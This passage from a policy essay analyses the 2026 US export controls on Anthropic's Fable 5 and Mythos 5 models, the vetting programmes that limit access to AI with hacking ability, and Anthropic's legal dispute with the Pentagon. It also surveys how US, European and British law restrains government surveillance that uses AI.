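Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. The government also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently, because only its safeguards kept the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5. A small gap in those safeguards might have indicated a larger one, and a short suspension would give people time to check. But this does not explain why access depended on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same trick. The most likely explanation is that export controls, which restrict foreigners' access, were the quickest legal tool available.

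The government ended the suspension in stages, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it released current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

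Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for research. In Bove (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, describes the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The conditions in his letter, as Baran reports them, all concern security and releases, though "alignment" with US interests could cover much more than hacking.

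Many legitimate users lost access during the ban. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was holding up defensive work. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos and lost access days after Anthropic offered it. Chatham House argues that such sudden changes make it harder for allies to cooperate on shared dangers, and that blocking a model just before release does not slow development of the next one.

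### How voluntary was it?

In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved. Chatham House notes that it reportedly did so at the government's request. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration now decided which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily.

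CNBC's source linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new programme that would put the White House in charge of approving companies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes the programme much more narrowly, as a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs, and does not mention approving users. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, treats the order's framework for early access as separate from Gold Eagle. Officials may have chosen users informally while setting up the clearinghouse, but the public documents don't show that Gold Eagle gave them this power.

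The two accounts of participation are partly compatible. A company can be legally free to choose its partners and still expect trouble if it ignores the government's advice, especially after Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the government can also pressure companies through contracts, research funding and export controls. The best evidence that participation was voluntary would be a company that gave a covered model to a partner officials had rejected and faced no consequences.

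Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. The White House said it finished the framework by its August deadline, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the "trusted partner" programme as highly sought after in corporate America, even though companies were confused about it. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal.

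Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because attackers could use a detailed benchmark to improve their tools. That reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing users. Telling a hospital that it needs a security team and better login controls to qualify would not help anyone attack it.

The framework reportedly excludes open models. If so, officials could influence who gets an American company's closed model but not who downloads a Chinese open model. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned in July that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules".

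### Published rules arrive in October

During the summer the companies widened access to some capabilities but kept others restricted. In August Anthropic offered more defenders the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, along with $35 million in credits for projects such as repairing open-source software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

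OpenAI divided users in a similar way that month with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Anthropic published much more detailed rules on 6 October, when it divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers:

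- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a paid account and government identification, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

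All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April. But according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), organisations in Project Glasswing move into the highest tier without a new review for current models. An organisation that joined through private discussions in the spring can therefore skip a review that newcomers must complete.

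The programme's rules also partly address top-down misuse. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These criteria could keep the models away from a company that builds surveillance tools for a repressive government. They offer less protection against the US government, which helps decide who gets the highest tier.

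A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but only to Anthropic. By December the rules also allowed Anthropic to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it saw activity that broke its policies. The rules mention no independent body that could overturn either decision. In April the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of cybersecurity work.

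Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on their internal controls on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises it as four layers of controls and audits. None of the four concerns the choice of users. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Those auditors could compare accepted and rejected applicants, but the accord does not require this.

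### How the decisions compare

| Decision | Who chose | Public criteria for users | Appeal | Whom it left out | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Broad: makers of critical software | None announced | Everyone outside about 50 organisations | Anthropic widened access in June and October |
| OpenAI's verified defenders | OpenAI | Identity and an approved purpose | None announced | People it could not verify | No end date |
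| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, June | Commerce Department | Nationality | None announced, but Anthropic negotiated | Foreigners by order, everyone in practice | After 18 days, but officials can reimpose it |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | OpenAI, with government approval | None known | None announced | Everyone outside about 20 customers | OpenAI presented it as a first stage |
| Anthropic's three tiers, October | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier | Detailed | Only a new application to Anthropic | Applicants without enough evidence | No end date |

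None of these decisions meets all five tests. The companies' criteria improved during the year, but a rejected applicant still could not appeal to anyone independent. The directive ended fastest, perhaps because it affected so many people, including paying customers who could complain. A rule that excluded only a few small organisations would face much less pressure.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that there are good reasons for different levels of access. It objects that companies and officials set the levels case by case, without shared standards or a clear remedy for those they exclude. It contrasts the June order with the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to a model for testing but sets out their powers publicly. The Act does not determine who may use a model, so it offers an example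 of open procedure but could not replace the American lists.

A fairer process could publish the criteria for approving users while keeping the hacking tests secret. Officials or companies would give rejected applicants written reasons, and a body independent of both would hear appeals. Each restriction would expire unless renewed. Appeals would take time, so this process would work better for deciding which hospitals get a model than for stopping an attack already under way. An emergency order could take effect immediately, with an independent review within days.

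### Delay, commercial advantage and state power

The 2026 restrictions could have had three effects: a temporary delay for the public, a commercial advantage for the chosen companies, and a lasting gain in state power. Only the third would entrench the government, that is, make it harder to remove or constrain later.

A growing list of users and a public release of similar capabilities would show that the limits on access were temporary, and much of the record fits this. Fable 5 reached the public about two months after Mythos Preview, though with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and the number of organisations in Project Glasswing quadrupled in the same period. But access to the full hacking capabilities still depends on approval, with no end date. Those limits would start to look permanent if the companies kept them after anyone could download an equally capable model.

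Approval probably gives companies a commercial advantage, but nobody has measured it. Several of Anthropic's first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Under the October programme, an approved company can apply to use Mythos in work for its customers, which a rejected competitor cannot do. Researchers could measure the advantage by comparing the sales and contracts of approved companies with those of similar companies that applied and were rejected. RUSI also expects the status of trusted partner to be valuable in itself, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

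The government did gain power in 2026. It obtained promises about Anthropic's future models, a say over who could use the highest tier, and a right to bring back the export controls. It also showed every other developer that it could make a company withdraw a popular product within hours. RUSI warns that companies are easier to pressure when they negotiate with the government one by one than when they can point to a common standard.

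It is less clear how long this power will last. Most of it rests on an executive order, informal requests and a company's promises, which a later president could abandon more easily than a law. But because these are not laws, Congress never had to approve them, and courts have had little to review. A law requiring government approval would be stronger evidence of a lasting gain in power, but it could also add the appeals and deadlines that the current arrangements lack.

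To entrench control, government power over access would also have to make the government harder to oppose. The most worrying sign so far is that Anthropic received the directive after a dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI sees the company as a public example of what the government can do. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 about two weeks later, and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after new security promises. Both actions are consistent with a genuine but badly handled concern about hacking.

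Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. The state therefore has a powerful tool that most people lack, but this is not evidence that officials use it to watch Americans. Evidence of entrenchment would be stronger if officials rejected a newspaper, an opposition party or a civil rights group but approved similar organisations that supported the government. The security explanation would then be hard to believe. Nobody outside the government can check for such a pattern while it keeps its list and its reasons secret.

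## Whether law and contracts can restrain a state that uses AI

Anthropic and the government were in a dispute over who decides what a state may do with AI months before the government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic refused two uses. The case tested how far a supplier's contract can restrain a government, and how much protection the law offers without such a contract.

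### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms for military customers. These terms allowed some work that the public terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

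In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

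On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

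In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had denied it a chance to respond. Her evidence included an email in which Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's case against Anthropic, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract. Michael sent it two days after he called the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

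The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the appeals court's case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that this statute requires no bad intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. It attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public criticism. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

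The Defense Department can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the other designation and the bans at several other agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

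### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, whose policies may change whenever its managers do. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never hold "veto power" over the department. Another concern is delay. Michael claimed that Anthropic's executives had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. During an attack, that delay could lead to deaths.

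Anthropic's best argument is that a company does not have to help with everything the law has failed to forbid. Anthropic also knows better than its customers where its model is likely to fail. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have let the government act without making Anthropic take part. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials add that no developer can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

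The two arguments are easier to reconcile than the lawsuits make them appear. Both sides accept that the department may choose another supplier, and the democratic argument supports that choice. It gives much less support to the ban. Lin pointed out in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that the ban would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The democratic argument also assumes that elected legislators have decided how the state may use AI. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), the security analyst Vivek Chilukuri calls the Pentagon's wish for full control within the law "completely reasonable", but complains that advanced AI lacks clear, current rules.

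### What a refusal achieves

The department soon found other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to MeriTalk, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

A government with many suppliers needs only one to agree. Suppose it asks eight companies for help with an abusive surveillance project, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all eight refuse is 43% (0.9⁸). If each is 50% likely to refuse, that chance falls to 0.4%. Even if all eight refused, the government could download an open-weight model.

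A refusal has more effect when the supplier has something its competitors lack. Officials kept working with Anthropic on Mythos after the designation, and news outlets reported in April that the NSA had begun using it. But this bargaining power lasts only until another developer catches up. The dispute also publicized a contract clause that few people would otherwise have heard of, though it showed other companies how refusing might harm them.

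OpenAI says its agreement also bans mass domestic surveillance. However, Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that the clause depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies usually treat the data they collect on Americans as incidental to a search for something else. For example, the US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans and, by its own definition, did so unintentionally.

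A better clause would still be hard to enforce. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual. The company could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude gave them, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic had therefore given up the main safeguards of structured access, and it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak.

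Training a model to refuse certain requests is more effective than a contract clause, because the training still applies wherever the model is used. But under the Washington ruling, the government can treat such training as a reason to exclude the supplier.

### One person's location data

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that the department needs no special restriction because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* replies that this depends on what counts as surveillance. The government does not count buying data, or collecting Americans' messages while watching foreigners. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the department specifically wanted Anthropic to let it analyze bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

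Police in the United States need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company, under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended this protection to much shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

But the app's owner can sell similar records to a data broker, and the Defense Intelligence Agency can buy them from the broker without a warrant. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits only what they can force a company to hand over. The records may not include the nurse's name, but a phone that is at her address at night and at her hospital during the day is easy to identify.

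The agency must then follow its own rules. It needs a purpose related to defence or foreign intelligence, and a 2024 policy calls for extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data. The policy doesn't specify that location data is sensitive. The agency itself decides whether the data contains a "substantial" volume of identifiable information about Americans, or reveals enough of their "pattern of life". If so, the agency also chooses the protections, such as limiting access or deleting Americans' details.

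An analyst could then ask a language model which people in the data are likely to attend a protest against deportations. No judge would see the question, and nobody would tell the nurse that her name was in the answer. If the model was wrong, she might face extra checks at the border without learning why. In a study that Just Security cites, five language models overestimated their chance of being correct by 20% to 60%.

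The requirement for a foreign purpose offers some protection, but the military has stretched it before. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence programme used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups, anti-war protesters and women's liberation groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Today the government could buy much of that information and have an AI model write the files.

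Congress has considered closing this gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar legislation, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

The president has meanwhile changed the rules on AI by himself. In June 2026 Trump replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security with one that requires agencies to respect privacy law and civil liberties but gives no details of how. The new memorandum promised a fuller framework for September. Such memoranda are a weak restraint on presidents, who write them and can cancel those of their predecessors.

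### One foreign-intelligence query

If the nurse also emails a cousin in Turkey whom the NSA has targeted under Section 702, the NSA gets her side of the conversation too. It doesn't need a warrant for either of them, because a special court approves the programme's general procedures instead of each target.

Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, puts the number of targets in 2025 at nearly 350,000. The government has not published how many Americans' messages it holds as a result. If, for illustration, each target exchanged messages with three different Americans, the number would be about a million.

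An FBI agent can later search this collection for the nurse's name. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed improper searches for people arrested around protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress responded with annual training and closer oversight of searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The agent now generally needs approval from a supervisor or a government lawyer, but not from a judge. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

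AI makes even these rules easier to avoid. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications, which describes an agent typing a name. An agent could instead ask a model who in the collection might be planning to obstruct deportations. That question names no American, but the model may read thousands of Americans' messages to answer it. The nurse's email could appear on the agent's screen even though nobody searched for her.

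The campaign group Restore the Fourth argues in *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* that reform must cover every time a government language model takes in an American's messages. Requiring a warrant each time could block harmless uses, such as sorting messages by language. A narrower rule could require a warrant before a system shows anyone an American's message or a conclusion about that person.

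Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* explains that Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Collection can continue for a time after the law expires, because existing court approvals remain valid until they run out. On 18 June, a coalition was still writing to House committee leaders about the law (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). In July, Patel described a programme that was still in use and for which Congress had made no rules on AI.

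Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that Section 702 is one of the few surveillance laws with an expiry date. No expiry date applies to data purchases, so agencies can continue them until Congress acts.

### Limits in Europe

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited:

- scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits, if this leads to unfair treatment in an unrelated part of life
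- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work on lawfully obtained data.

It also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, but with broader exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Weaker rules apply to searching recorded footage afterwards, although this could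 identify everyone at a demonstration just as well.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The police would need approval to scan a square for a murder suspect, but the Act would not require a security service to get approval to scan the same square for suspected subversives. If the police used the security service's system for ordinary crime, the Act would apply. National law may still restrain the security service, but it varies by country.

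The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It requires governments to use AI in ways consistent with human rights, but it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* notes that most international agreements have a national security exception. American contracts also leave non-Americans unprotected. Anthropic's refusal concerned the surveillance of Americans, so it would not have protected the nurse's cousin.

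The older European Convention on Human Rights does cover intelligence agencies. In 2021 its court ruled that Britain's system for intercepting messages in bulk had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved the warrants. The court accepted that bulk interception could be lawful with better safeguards. But its rulings restrain a government only if that government obeys them. In 2023, a year after the Council of Europe expelled Russia, the court ruled against the country in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow police had apparently traced with face recognition after he protested alone on the metro.

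British law now requires both a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve the most intrusive warrants. It also regulates large sets of personal data, including those an agency buys. A British agency that bought the nurse's location records would generally need a warrant to keep and examine them, whereas the American rules depend largely on how an agency obtained the data. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the British rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly to help the agencies train AI. Agency heads can approve these datasets themselves if a commissioner has already approved the category.

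People in Britain can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that an agency watched them, which is often impossible. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years broken rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. During that time ministers and commissioners approved warrants without knowing how serious the problem was, and requiring both to sign offers little protection if the agency misleads them.

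### Designs that could bind the user

Some proposals would make misuse harder to carry out or hide. Each depends on different parties, usually including the agency using the AI.

Requiring a warrant for AI queries would mean an official needs a judge's approval to get the data. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* explains that the Government Surveillance Reform Act would let an agent check whether the nurse appears in the Section 702 collection, but the agent would need a warrant to read her messages. This answers the agencies' complaint that they often need a preliminary search to get enough evidence for a warrant.

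With AI, the judge would also have to approve the question an agency asks the model. A warrant to find people who discussed a particular bomb plot is very different from one to find people who hold extreme views, even if the model reads the same messages. Congress would have to require this by law, and agencies would have to describe their evidence honestly. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. A judge who hears only from the government has little chance of noticing such errors.

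Logs can help investigators discover misuse, provided officials cannot alter them. In one design, the system calculates a short code, or "fingerprint", from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody deletes last Tuesday's search for the nurse, every later fingerprint stops matching. The agency could recalculate them all, so a court or another outside body must regularly receive a copy of the latest one. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed how courts, agencies and companies could publish similar codes for secret surveillance orders, which would commit them to a record without revealing its contents.

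One typed question can set off thousands of searches, so the log would have to include every search the AI makes and every message it opens. The log still couldn't record a search an official ran on a copy of the data elsewhere, or show that an official's stated reason was false. The agency must therefore send all its searches through the system, and someone independent must read the results.

Outside auditors could do that reading. They could also test the system by adding invented people to a copy of the data and checking whether it would list them for attending an opposition rally. They would need security clearances, access to the model, the power to publish at least some of their findings, and protection from the government they audit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose report helped end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, lost its quorum in January 2025 when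 Trump dismissed three of its members.

The last design would let investigators get the answer to a narrow question without seeing the rest of the data. Suppose somebody robs three banks, and the police want to know which phones were near all three. If the area has a million phones, and each had an independent 2% chance of being near each bank, ordinary requests to the phone companies would give the police records of nearly 60,000 phones. Besides the robber's phone, only about eight would have been near all three banks.

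In 2014 Aaron Segal and colleagues described a way to find those few phones without exposing the others. Several independent agencies each scramble every phone number on the three lists with a secret key. The order in which they do this doesn't affect the result, so a number on all three lists ends up as the same code on each. The agencies can then compare the codes and decode only those that appear on every list. No agency can decode a number unless all the others agree.

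This method works only if the phone companies provide accurate lists, at least one of the agencies is honest, and the police have no other way to get the data. A police force that can buy everyone's location data from a broker has no reason to use the method. The same calculation could identify everyone who attended three opposition rallies, so a judge would still have to refuse that request.
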